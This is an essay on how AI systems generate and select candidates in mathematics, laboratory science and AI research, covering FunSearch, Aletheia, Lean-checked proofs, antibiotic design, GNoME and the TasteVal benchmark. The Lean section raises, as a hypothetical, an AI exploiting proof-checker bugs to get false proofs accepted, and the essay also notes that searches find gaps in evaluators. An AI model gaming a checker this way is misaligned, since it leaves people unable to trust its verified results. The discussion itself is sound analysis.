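FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that Romera-Paredes and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, finds mathematical objects by writing programs that build them. Its best-known result concerns cap sets, which are sets of points with no three in a line, chosen from a grid with three positions along each dimension. The aim is to find the largest such set. In eight dimensions, the largest known cap set had 496 points until FunSearch found one with 512.

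The eight-dimensional grid has 6,561 points, so the number of possible sets has nearly 2,000 digits. FunSearch searched these sets indirectly, by having a language model write a short function that decided the order in which to try points. A fixed program then went through the points in that order, adding each one unless it would complete a line. As with AM's concepts, a short program can describe a very regular object, so much of the selection came from representing the sets as programs.

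*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the same kind of loop in AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor:

1. A person writes an evaluator, which scores programs, and a simple program to start from.
2. The system puts some of the best programs so far into a prompt.
3. A language model writes altered versions of them.
4. The evaluator runs each new program and scores the result, for instance by counting the points in the set.
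5. The system keeps the best programs and returns to step 2.

According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct programs with high scores go back into the collection. To prevent near-duplicates from taking over, the system can divide the collection into islands that evolve separately, or reserve places for programs of different lengths and complexity.

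Every candidate gets the full test, so none of this is pruning in the sense used here. The scores help by changing what the model writes next. Suppose a record-breaking program needs three improvements to the starting one, and the model has a 1 in 100 chance of making each improvement in any attempt. If every attempt starts from the original program, a single attempt must make all three, which happens about once in a million attempts. If each improvement raises the score and the next attempt starts from the improved program, about 300 attempts are enough.

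This works only if the score rises with each improvement, which it did not in DENDRAL. Mathematical proofs have the same problem, because a proof missing one step fails the check just as a nonsensical one does.

### How many samples, and what each part adds

FunSearch did need to generate many programs. Each run used on the order of a million, and only 4 of 140 runs found the set of 512 points, or about one success for every 35 million programs. At that rate, about 100 runs would give a 95 per cent chance of at least one success.

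Later systems needed far fewer samples. AlphaEvolve's developers reported in 2025 that it needed thousands where FunSearch had used millions. It rewrites whole programs instead of one short function and, unlike FunSearch, it benefits from stronger language models. Later that year, the company Sakana AI reported that its system ShinkaEvolve had used about 150 samples to beat the record for packing 26 circles into a square. These figures exaggerate the progress, because circle packing may be easier to improve than cap sets and Sakana had AlphaEvolve's result to aim at. Still, better generators seem to have greatly reduced the number of samples needed.

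AlphaEvolve's developers also tested the system on two problems with parts removed one at a time. The results got worse when the model always started from the original program, when the prompt lacked background on the problem, and when a small model wrote all the programs. So evolutionary selection and model quality both matter. They did not remove the evaluator, since the loop would then have nothing to select by. To measure the evaluator's contribution, they could have added random errors to its scores.

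*CodeEvolve* (2025) gives further evidence that the search procedure matters. This open-source system beat two others, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on 6 of 9 problems with matched configurations and budgets. This result is in slight tension with the finding by Ríos-García and others that the software around a model mattered very little. But the systems they studied had no exact evaluator to guide them, and 6 wins out of 9 could easily be luck.

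People have to write the evaluator, which can take longer than the search itself. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. The search is thorough enough to find any gap between what the evaluator rewards and what the mathematician wants. Once the evaluator is right, testing takes almost no effort.

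### Seven hundred Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom has collected on a website. On 31 October 2025, the site marked 685 of its 1,105 problems as open, according to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems that the site had not marked as solved, so the label was not reliable.

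In early 2026, Feng, Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried 700 of the problems marked open using Aletheia, an agent that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language, checks them and revises them (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*). Human experts then graded the proofs that passed Aletheia's own check. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) breaks down the final 13.

| Stage | Number |
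|---|---|
| Problems tried | 700 |
| Candidate solutions that passed the AI's check | 212 |
| Candidates that experts could grade definitively | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and an answer to the intended question | 13 |
| Apparently new and found without human help | 5 |

The other eight of the 13 already had solutions in the literature. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) counts four open problems that Aletheia solved by itself.

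Human checking was the limit here. The experts had to grade about 15 candidates for each one that answered the intended question, and 40 for each apparently new solution. They then had to search decades of scattered papers to find out whether these solutions were new. With ten times as many candidates, they would have had about 2,000 to grade. The AI's own check reduced the load, but more than two thirds of the proofs it passed were wrong.

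Fifty candidates proved something true that was not what Erdős had meant to ask. Some problems have a trivial answer if read literally, because Erdős left out a condition that any specialist would assume. A better check of the reasoning would not have removed these candidates, because to reject them someone has to know what makes the question interesting.

### What a proof checker settles

A proof assistant would have rejected most of the wrong proofs. AI companies mostly use one called Lean, a programming language in which every step of a proof must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks the steps in the same way whether the proof came from an expert or a random search.

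Formal checking has a very good record. OpenAI released results on 372 open problems on 6 October 2026, 42 per cent of them with a complete Lean proof. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 3 proofs that OpenAI had withdrawn and 14 that had needed repairs within four days. Six weeks later, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that nobody had yet needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had failed.

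Lean can accept a false proof if its kernel has a bug, and Aaronson mentions past bugs that allowed proofs of 0 = 1. He thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such a bug, though he sees no sign that one has. This is the problem described earlier, in which a judge fails under hard selection. The more attempts a system makes to prove a false statement, the more likely it is to find a bug that lets it succeed, so a checker that is safe for human proofs may need strengthening for machine ones.

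People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means, but this is usually much less work than checking the proof. One of the October results, about the Riemann zeta function, has a 199-page proof but a nine-line formal statement, which uses a standard library's definition of the function. Lean can't check whether a result is new, though. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* recounts that GPT-5.2 Pro proved several Erdős problems in January 2026, with formal proofs, and that one turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

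A formal proof also doesn't show what a result is good for. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with n, whatever the method. 3-SAT is the problem of finding values for n yes-or-no variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. The best method known in August took about 1.307ⁿ steps, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*. For 100 variables, that is about 400 billion steps, compared with 10³⁰ for trying every combination. The new algorithms take 2^o(n) steps, which means that the exponent becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of n as n grows.

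Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possible solution on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input, so the refutation will not speed up any program, but it matters a great deal to theorists, who had based many other results on the hypothesis. Szeider also confirmed that the formal statement expresses the intended result, though with a slightly weaker bound.

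### What the companies disclosed in autumn 2026

The developers have disclosed very different amounts about how they got their results. OpenAI's largest known effort was on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that a smooth flow can, in finite time, develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down. Cole (2026), in *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof*, reports that 10,000 agents ran for 88 hours and that formal verification took another 17. If all the agents ran throughout, the 88 hours amount to about a century of agent time.

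The October release was much cheaper. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372, or 9 per cent. According to Leech and colleagues, 63 per cent of these were full solutions and another 27 per cent covered special cases. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most came from one prompt to one agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing per result. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this is 1 to 20 million tokens (pieces of words) and costs $100 to $1,000. If each failure cost as much as a success, the cost per published result, including failures, was about 11 times that, or at most about $11,000.

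One of the 372 was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximations is as hard as the hardest problems in the class NP. Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years. In messages her husband quotes in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she calls the paper impossible to read without AI's help. She says it introduces "a completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction, unlike the long code and the short code that specialists know. She still suspects a more natural proof exists.

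Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with 14 million output tokens and no human input, and that researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. This account doesn't give the number of runs or make clear whether the 14 million tokens include failed ones. The paper cites work on the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system, and on the rank of tensors, which suggests that the model drew on algebra quite far from the usual study of 3-SAT. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), so the main idea was compact enough for people to extract quickly.

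The least documented case is the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how evenly the prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians have a good estimate of how many primes there are up to x, and the hypothesis implies that its error is never much more than √x. In October, OpenAI's model proved a weaker bound of roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10¹⁶, ignoring smaller factors, that allows an error of 10¹⁴ instead of 10⁸. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of Lean. Aaronson, who reported the proof, doesn't say how many attempts it took or how many of the ideas were Alpöge's, and he expects mathematicians to need years to understand it.

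### Many samples, a better generator, or selection within reasoning

Large numbers of separate attempts explain FunSearch's cap set result fairly well, though even there the scores guided each run. They don't explain most of the October results well, if the reports include all the computing used. Three hours may be enough for dozens of attempts at a proof, but not for millions. OpenAI did try many problems, about 4,000, but most of the public attention went to a handful of the successes, which makes the model look more reliable on famous problems than it was.

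However, "one prompt to one agent" could still describe one of many attempts. A company can send the same prompt a thousand times and report only the attempt that worked. By the earlier formula for exact tests, this would probably turn up even a proof that the model finds only once in a thousand attempts, and the proof's token count would look the same as if the model succeeded every time. OpenAI has published statistics on the number of problems it attempted, but the number of attempts per problem would show how reliably the model succeeds.

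Anthropic and OpenAI reached some of the same results at about the same time, which is some evidence that their successes weren't rare luck. Both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October. On 23 November, both released proofs of Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the question whether P equals NP. Their bounds differed. Ignoring constants, Anthropic's grows as exp(log^(4/3) n) and OpenAI's as exp(log^(5/4) n) (Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). Two such matches would be surprising if each success had been a one-in-a-thousand accident. But they could also have happened because a company put more effort into a problem after hearing that a rival was close. *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) describes three computer scientists who reacted this way, rushing out a milestone result of their own because of a rumoured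 AI proof.

The remaining possibilities are that the generator reaches good ideas in few tries, or that the model selects among ideas during its long reasoning. The length of the reasoning makes some selection very likely. Fourteen million tokens is about ten million words, and very little of that can have ended up in the paper. Checking each step as it is made would also greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. If a proof needs twenty steps and a model gets each right half the time, a complete attempt succeeds about once in a million tries. A model that can recognise a bad step and try again needs only about forty attempts at single steps. If the model judges steps reliably, this checking plays the same role in a proof as the evaluator's scores do in FunSearch.

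A system can also select among goals. *Thinking Like a Mathematician* (2026) describes a workflow in which AI revises its intermediate questions when counterexamples show they are wrong. The system proved a 2014 conjecture by Jean-François Le Gall about random triangulations and reached its targets on two other long-standing problems. The same infrastructure without this workflow did not reach the target on two of the three problems. The conditions differed between the runs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the workflow's effect, but the recorded proofs depend on results that came from the revised goals.

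Selection cannot supply an idea that was never proposed, and some of the October ideas were unusual. One paper concerns whether any algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues explain that people had been stuck because they could not find a suitable way to define the whole numbers within the fractions, and that the model's proof avoids defining them. This looks like the matchstick puzzles, where people had to give up an assumption about how to proceed. Aaronson also lists a faster method of multiplying matrices that takes a completely different approach from earlier ones. But the contribution of the October result on the Riemann zeta function, as described in its paper, is to make two existing methods compatible, which is the kind of synthesis that models favoured in the comparison by Chen and colleagues.

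The most plausible explanation is therefore that models already propose good steps fairly often and discard the bad ones during long reasoning. Navier–Stokes may be an exception, but the 10,000 agents divided up a proof and shared their results rather than making independent attempts, so the size of the effort doesn't show that volume was what mattered.

It is harder to say how much each part contributes. Unlike Poincaré's unconscious mind, a language model leaves a written record of its reasoning, so one could count the ideas it tried and dropped, although the record may omit some of the selection. OpenAI has published only summaries, for ten results, and Leech and colleagues object to calling them reasoning traces. The companies could also test this by giving a model one attempt of 14 million tokens at some problems and 140 separate attempts of 100,000 tokens at others of similar difficulty.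 If the short attempts solved as many problems, making many attempts would be enough. If only the long ones succeeded, the model must be building on its earlier work. Repeating the long attempts with the model's ability to check that work switched off, or replaced by a weaker model's, would then show how much of the success came from judgement.

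## Discovery where testing is slow and costly: laboratory science

Biologists have no equivalent of a proof checker. Zitnik writes that each test in biomedical research is slow and costly and gives only part of the answer. A laboratory can run only a small share of the experiments its scientists think of, so it matters how they choose. Researchers used an early robot scientist to compare three ways of choosing directly.

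### Choosing experiments by information and price

In *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004), King, Whelan and colleagues gave an early version of the yeast robot Adam a problem with a known answer. Yeast makes three of its amino acids through a series of chemical reactions, most of which need a particular enzyme. The robot had to find out which gene codes for which enzyme. In each experiment, it took yeast with one gene removed, added one or two chemicals to the food, and measured whether the yeast grew.

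In an example from *Refining Metabolic Network Models in the Robot Scientist Project* (Craven, 2009), yeast without the gene YPR060C cannot grow on the basic growth medium. Adding chorismate doesn't help, but adding prephenate, which yeast normally makes from chorismate, does. The yeast must therefore need the missing gene to turn chorismate into prephenate.

According to Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments*, the robot had eight genes and nine chemicals. Used singly or in pairs, the chemicals gave 45 options for each gene, or 360 possible experiments. The robot could handle four genes every two days, so running all the experiments would have taken about 180 days. The researchers allowed it five rounds, or ten days.

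They compared three rules. One chose experiments at random, and another always chose the cheapest. The third estimated how much the whole investigation would cost if it began with a given experiment, as King, Young and colleagues (2005), in *The Robot Scientist Project*, explain:

expected total cost = C + p × m × J₁ + (1 − p) × m × J₀

C is the price of the experiment and m is the average price of the others. The probability that the yeast will grow, p, is the sum of the probabilities of all the hypotheses that predict growth. J₁ and J₀ estimate how many more experiments the robot will need if the yeast grows and if it doesn't. Singling out a hypothesis with a probability of 1 in 8 takes three yes-or-no answers, because 8 = 2³, and J averages the number of answers needed over the remaining hypotheses, rounding up. The robot ran the experiment with the lowest expected total price.

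Suppose there are eight equally likely hypotheses and the other experiments cost £40 on average. A £20 experiment that splits the hypotheses four against four leaves two more experiments to do, so the total is £20 + 2 × £40 = £100. A £10 experiment that tests only one hypothesis will probably leave seven, which need up to three more experiments, so the total is £10 + ⅞ × 3 × £40 = £115. The robot would therefore choose the £20 experiment. If that experiment cost £40 instead, its total would be £120 and the robot would choose the £10 one.

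Following this rule cost about a third as much as always choosing the cheapest experiment, and about a hundredth as much as choosing at random.

Much of the hundredfold saving came from avoiding one chemical, phosphoenolpyruvate, which cost 9,375 units, while the other eight cost between 10 and 633. If the price of a pair is the sum of the prices of its two chemicals, a random experiment cost about 2,100 units on average, and excluding this chemical alone would have reduced that to about 270. The threefold saving is better evidence that information matters, because the cheapest-first rule also avoided expensive chemicals.

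Nine graduate computer scientists and biologists tried the same task. The best of them needed about as many rounds as the robot did, so the rule only matched good human judgement. The rule also worked even though about a quarter of the robot's growth measurements were unreliable.

For five of the eight genes, no rule could have narrowed the hypotheses to one, because the chemicals needed to tell the remaining ones apart were not available. In these cases the limit was the set of possible tests, and neither more hypotheses nor better selection would have helped.

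The problem was also small enough for the program to list every hypothesis. When King and colleagues planned a larger robot, they calculated that testing all pairs of 500 chemicals on 6,000 genes would take 1.5 billion experiments. At the planned 1,000 a day, these would take about 4,000 years. Craven reports that the larger system investigated 20 hypotheses about enzymes whose genes were unknown, and that experiments confirmed 12. A program had done much of the selection before the robot started, by comparing genes across species to suggest likely candidates.

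### From 107 million molecules to halicin

Someone looking for a new antibiotic starts with millions of molecules, nearly all of them useless. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance in Pediatrics* describes how Jonathan Stokes and colleagues used a neural network to choose among them in 2020. The researchers first tested 2,335 molecules and found that about 1 in 20 stopped the bacterium *E. coli* from growing. They then trained the network on these results and used it to score molecules that were not in the training data.

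The network first ranked a library of about 6,000 existing drugs and drug candidates. Of the 99 top-ranked molecules the researchers tested, 51 stopped the bacteria growing, compared with only 2 of the 63 lowest-ranked. One of the 51 was halicin, which is chemically unlike ordinary antibiotics and cured infections in mice. The network then scored 107 million molecules from an online database. The researchers tested 23 of these, and eight worked.

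Testing the lowest-ranked molecules as well showed that the ranking helped predict which molecules were active. With the network, the laboratory needed about two tests to find each active molecule, compared with about 20 in the training set. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the network's benefit, because the drug library included relatives of known antibiotics, which are easy to recognise.

Training the network had also taken 2,335 laboratory tests. That is a lot for a library of 6,000 molecules, which the researchers could nearly have tested in full. It is very few for 107 million, which a laboratory running 1,000 tests a day would need almost 300 years to test. So the large pool was useful only because the researchers had the network to screen it, and the pool's size was the main reason the network was worth training.

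### Designed molecules that chemists could not make

Five years later, a group that again included James Collins, the senior scientist on the halicin study, used models to design new molecules instead of searching a library (Krishnan and colleagues, 2025, *A generative deep learning approach to de novo antibiotic design*). According to Fierce Biotech's *Generative AI models build new antibiotics starting from a single atom*, the researchers used a model trained on about 40,000 chemicals. MIT News reports more than 36 million designs. The designs targeted *Staphylococcus aureus*, which includes the drug-resistant strain MRSA, and the bacterium that causes gonorrhoea.

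| Stage | *S. aureus* | Gonorrhoea |
|---|---|---|
| Molecules designed | over 29 million | about 7 million |
| Shortlist after computer filters | about 90 | 80 |
| Made and tested | 22 | 2 |
| Active in the laboratory | 6 | 1 |
| Lead compound that worked in mice | DN1 | NG1 |

The figures for *S. aureus* come from Crisis Response Journal (2025), and those for the gonorrhoea shortlist come from Particle.news' *MIT Uses Generative AI to Design Two Novel Antibiotics That Beat Superbugs*. The 7 million figure is the difference between the two totals. The other figures agree with a later review, *Artificial Intelligence-Integrated Proteome-Wide Target Prioritization for Drug Discovery against Multidrug-Resistant Neisseria gonorrhoeae*, which reports that 24 molecules were tested and seven were active.

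In the gonorrhoea search, the computer filters halved the number of candidates about 16 times, leaving 80. Chemists could make only two of those. That cut was equivalent to another five halvings, but it was unrelated to how well the molecules killed bacteria. Some of the other 78 might have been excellent antibiotics, but nobody will find out unless someone works out how to synthesise them. DENDRAL's designers would have recognised the problem. If the generator in the gonorrhoea search had built only molecules that chemists know how to make, the whole shortlist could have gone to the laboratory.

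In the laboratory, 7 of 24 molecules were active, a success rate similar to the 8 of 23 in 2020. The two studies used different bacteria and standards, so the match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that designing molecules did not make each test more likely to succeed. Design gave the researchers access to kinds of molecule that no library contained. This matters for antibiotics because bacteria often already resist anything similar to an existing drug.

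All the tests in the table take days or weeks. Human trials of DN1 and NG1 are still years away. Success in mice predicts success in patients only imperfectly, and Scannell and Bosley's argument about validity applies to every step of the funnel.

### Predicted crystals and the dispute over novelty

The largest and most disputed effort to filter candidates has been in materials science. In 2023, Google DeepMind published results from GNoME, a system that searches for stable crystals. A crystal is stable if its atoms could not reach a lower energy by rearranging into other compounds. GNoME proposed new crystals, mostly by swapping elements in known ones, and a neural network predicted which would be stable. Researchers then tested the most promising ones with a slower quantum-mechanical calculation and used the results to train the network further. Over several rounds, the share of tested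 structures that were stable rose from under 6 per cent to over 80 per cent, which cut the average number of calculations per stable structure from at least 17 to little more than one.

GNoME found 2.2 million crystal structures, of which about 380,000 were the most stable. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of them. In the same year, the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, tried to make 58 compounds that calculations predicted to be stable, and reported making 41 in 17 days. At that pace, the A-Lab would need about 300 years to attempt all 380,000 crystals.

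The chemists Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues soon re-examined the A-Lab's X-ray data and concluded that the lab had made no new materials. The software had misread many of the X-ray patterns. About two thirds of the successes were probably known compounds in which different metals randomly share the same positions. The predictions had assumed that each metal has its own positions, so a known disordered compound looked like a new ordered one. The Berkeley group accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better, but said its aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory can do.

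Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined GNoME's list and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were minor variations on known crystals, and thousands contained rare radioactive elements that are impractical to use in products.

These objections concern the calculation used as the test, not the number of candidates or the network's ability to predict the calculation's results, which was very good. The calculation shows whether an idealised crystal would be stable at absolute zero, which is weak evidence of whether anyone can make it and no evidence of whether anyone would want it. The confusion over disordered compounds came from a fault in the representation, and a larger search with the same representation would have produced more of the same mistakes.

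### How the co-scientist ranks hypotheses

Antibiotics and crystals at least have training data. For a hypothesis about the cause of a disease there may be no similar results to learn from. Google's AI co-scientist, a group of language-model agents that the company introduced in 2025, therefore has its hypotheses compete in a tournament:

1. One agent writes hypotheses based on the literature, and another reviews them for errors and novelty.
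2. Each new hypothesis gets a rating of 1,200 points.
3. A ranking agent compares two hypotheses at a time. For the leading ones it simulates a debate between scientists before choosing a winner.
4. The winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if it had the lower rating.
5. Other agents combine or improve the best hypotheses, and the new versions join the tournament.

The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which

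probability that A beats B = 1/(1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

A lead of 100 points therefore means a 64 per cent chance of winning the next comparison, and a lead of 200 means 76 per cent. Apart from its scale, this is the formula that Bao's group used to train a judge on scientists' preferences. In the co-scientist, however, a language model decides every match, so a high rating means that the model consistently picked the hypothesis as the more convincing one. More matches average out random errors in the ranking, but they don't remove a preference that the model shows every time.

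Google checked the ratings against difficult science questions with known answers, and higher-rated answers were more often correct. This is encouraging, though recognising a correct answer is easier than predicting an experiment's result. In Bao's survey, models' ratings of new hypotheses agreed only weakly with scientists' ratings.

Researchers tested some of the co-scientist's proposals in three areas. It suggested existing drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, and several, including KIRA6, slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in the laboratory. It suggested targets for treating liver fibrosis, and drugs aimed at some of these reduced scarring in small lumps of lab-grown liver tissue. In the third area, it proposed that certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria by using the tails of different viruses. José Penadés and colleagues in London had already shown this in experiments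 but had not yet published it. However, the system had access to an earlier paper they had published about the same pieces of DNA and virus tails, so it had less to work out than it seemed.

DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, points out that experts chose which proposals to test in the laboratory. The tournament and the experts therefore share credit for the successes, much as Eurisko and Lenat share credit for Eurisko's fleets. To find out what the tournament contributes, researchers would have to test low-ranked proposals alongside high-ranked ones, as Stokes's group did with molecules. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, notes that *Nature* has since published work on the co-scientist alongside work on Robin, a similar system from the nonprofit FutureHouse. Robin identified a possible treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common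 cause of blindness.

### A growing backlog of hypotheses

If AI makes hypotheses easy to produce and laboratories stay the same, untested hypotheses should pile up. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in *AI in Science: Early Insights*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. They surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week by using AI and spending most of that time on more research. The journalist Peter Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to a later stage of research, such as physical experiments or data collection.

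Of the researchers who saved time by using AI, 46 per cent spent more than a quarter of that time checking its work. The researchers came from online panels, which may include too many heavy users of AI, and people are not very good at estimating how much time they have saved.

A growing backlog of untested hypotheses doesn't prove that testing is the limit. Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a month, and its scientists used to think of ten a month but now think of fifteen. After a year, 60 are waiting. If the extra hypotheses are poor and the scientists can tell, the backlog doesn't slow discovery. If they can't tell, discovery slows because they test poor hypotheses in place of better ones. If some of the extra hypotheses are excellent and the scientists can recognise them, the laboratory will discover more with the same number of tests.

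The survey cannot distinguish these cases. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports Codreanu's comment that the study did not look at the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspected many were worth considering. About half the researchers also said AI encouraged them to choose safer projects, which would add to the caution Bao's group found.

A 2024 paper on who benefits from extra candidates is not evidence for its conclusion, though the conclusion may still be right. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, reported that an AI tool had greatly increased the number of materials discovered at a large company, and that the best scientists gained the most because they could judge which of the tool's suggestions were worth testing. Economists and journalists cited the paper widely, and *A new golden age of discovery* (2024), an essay on AI policy for science, linked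 to it. In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or in the truth of the research, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn.

### Is testing the only limit?

Many people now describe testing as the limit on science. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validation the new bottleneck and says the biggest question for policymakers and funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas. Even so, AI may be able to do much for laboratory science before anyone builds more laboratories.

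But the number of tests a discovery takes depends on how well scientists choose them. The robot's rule got the same results for a third of the money, and the halicin network cut the tests per active molecule from about 20 to 2. In the earlier example of rare true hypotheses, the stricter filter would let a laboratory that can run 63 tests a year make about nine discoveries a year instead of one, with no new equipment.

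DeBardeleben considers a world in which machine reasoning is abundant, and accepts part of this reply. Capable AI would make selection easier too, and a validated simulation can rule out many candidates before any experiment. But he argues that reasoning cannot supply a measurement nobody has made. Simulations also need measurements to show where they can be trusted. He warns that a laboratory that ranks candidates one at a time can miss an error they all share, because each looks reasonable by itself, so it should reserve some capacity for experiments that could expose such an error. The A-Lab would have benefited from checking early whether its compounds really had ordered crystal structures.

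Building more laboratories is also possible, but robots don't yet help with every kind of test. James Zou, who develops AI systems for biomedical research at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories are mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Automated laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive.

As described earlier, better selection can improve results only so far. When half the molecules tested in a dish are active, as in the halicin study, perfect selection could only double the yield. Clinical trials leave much more room for improvement, since about nine in ten drugs that enter them fail. Suppose a company runs one ten-year trial programme at a time. If each programme has a 1 in 10 chance of success, the company waits 100 years on average for a new drug. Raising the chance to 1 in 2 cuts the average wait to 20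 years, but even perfect selection couldn't cut it below ten, because each programme takes that long.

Models that predict the results of these slow tests are also the hardest to train. Stokes's group could produce 2,335 training examples in its own laboratory, but a model that predicts what a drug will do in patients needs data from patients, and each new result takes years.

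## Research on AI by AI agents: more experiments or better ones

In AI research, as in mathematics, a program can often score an idea without asking an expert. Many AI results are numbers, such as a trained model's error on text it was not trained on. But getting the number usually means training a model, which takes scarce computing power. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that a new training method may need millions of dollars of compute before anyone knows whether it helps the largest models. Researchers therefore try most ideas on small models first to choose which to test on large ones. As with testing drugs in mice, the value of these small experiments depends on how well they predict the results of the large ones.

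### How TasteVal separates taste from coding

An agent that does badly at research may have chosen poor experiments or made mistakes in its code. Sherburn and Oliver Jaffe designed TasteVal, a benchmark published in October 2026, to measure only the choice and interpretation of experiments. Each run works as follows:

1. The person or model being tested, called the Researcher, reads the task and describes an experiment in words.
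2. A second agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 (a powerful AI chip) and reports the results. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, and it doesn't know whether it is working for a person or a model.
3. The Researcher reads the report and designs the next experiment.
4. The run ends after 40 hours of computing on the chip, or after 120 hours in all if that comes first.

Other models check the messages in both directions. They reject descriptions that leave research decisions to the Coder, and reports in which the Coder offers advice.

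Sherburn and Jaffe keep all eight tasks secret so that no model can train on them, but they published one task that they had decided not to use. In it, the Researcher has to choose 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages, so that a small model trained on the selection predicts good text well in all nine.

Twenty-four experts took part, at least two per task. They had research experience in their task's field and had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. The best attempt at each task became the expert baseline. Sherburn and Jaffe then tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, with six runs per task.

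Sherburn and Jaffe's main measure is the compute multiplier. If the expert reaches a final score after 40 GPU-hours and a model reaches the same score after 20, the model's multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model does worse than the expert, the comparison uses the model's final score instead. For example, a model that takes 40 GPU-hours to reach a score the expert reached after 10 has a multiplier of 10/40 = 0.25. Very weak models never reach even the expert's first score, so they compare these models with others from the same period and link the comparisons in a chain.

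### Large savings in compute, small gains in the final score

In the table, a final score of 0 means no better than a deliberately weak solution, and 1 means as good as the best expert.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Final score | Experiments proposed per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 | 24 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 1.09 | 24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 1.13 | 25 |
| Human experts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 49 |
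| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 37 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 44 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 85 |

The 95 per cent interval for Opus 5.5 is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because its multiplier varied a lot between tasks. The intervals for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra include 1, so these models may be no better than the experts. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the human baseline is the best of at least two attempts, while each model's figure is an average over its runs.

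Until December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14.0 months. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months (interval 1.7 to 5.0). If that pace continued, it would bring several forecasts of AI progress forward. But final scores have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout.

The two measures can differ this much because progress slows towards the end of a run. If an expert's last 20 hours add only a few per cent to the score, a slightly better researcher can match the expert's final result in half the time and still finish only a few per cent ahead. A multiplier of 2.3 therefore doesn't mean results 2.3 times as good. Such a multiplier is most useful to a laboratory that has other experiments to run with the saved compute.

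### More training runs or more thought

The best models proposed half as many experiments as the experts and far fewer than GPT-4. These counts are hard to compare because Fable 5.1 often put several training runs into one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time. Every Researcher also had the same 40 hours, so running more experiments meant making them shorter.

In a closer comparison, Sherburn and Jaffe had Opus 4.8 work alone, writing and running its own code instead of going through the Coder. It carried out about three times as many training runs, but its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 through the Coder. That difference is well within the margin of error, which is wide enough that a moderate effect in either direction is still possible. Working alone, the agent had its work scored about half as often, so the extra runs did not mean it tested three times as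 many candidates. It was also slightly more likely to pursue improvements that were only noise.

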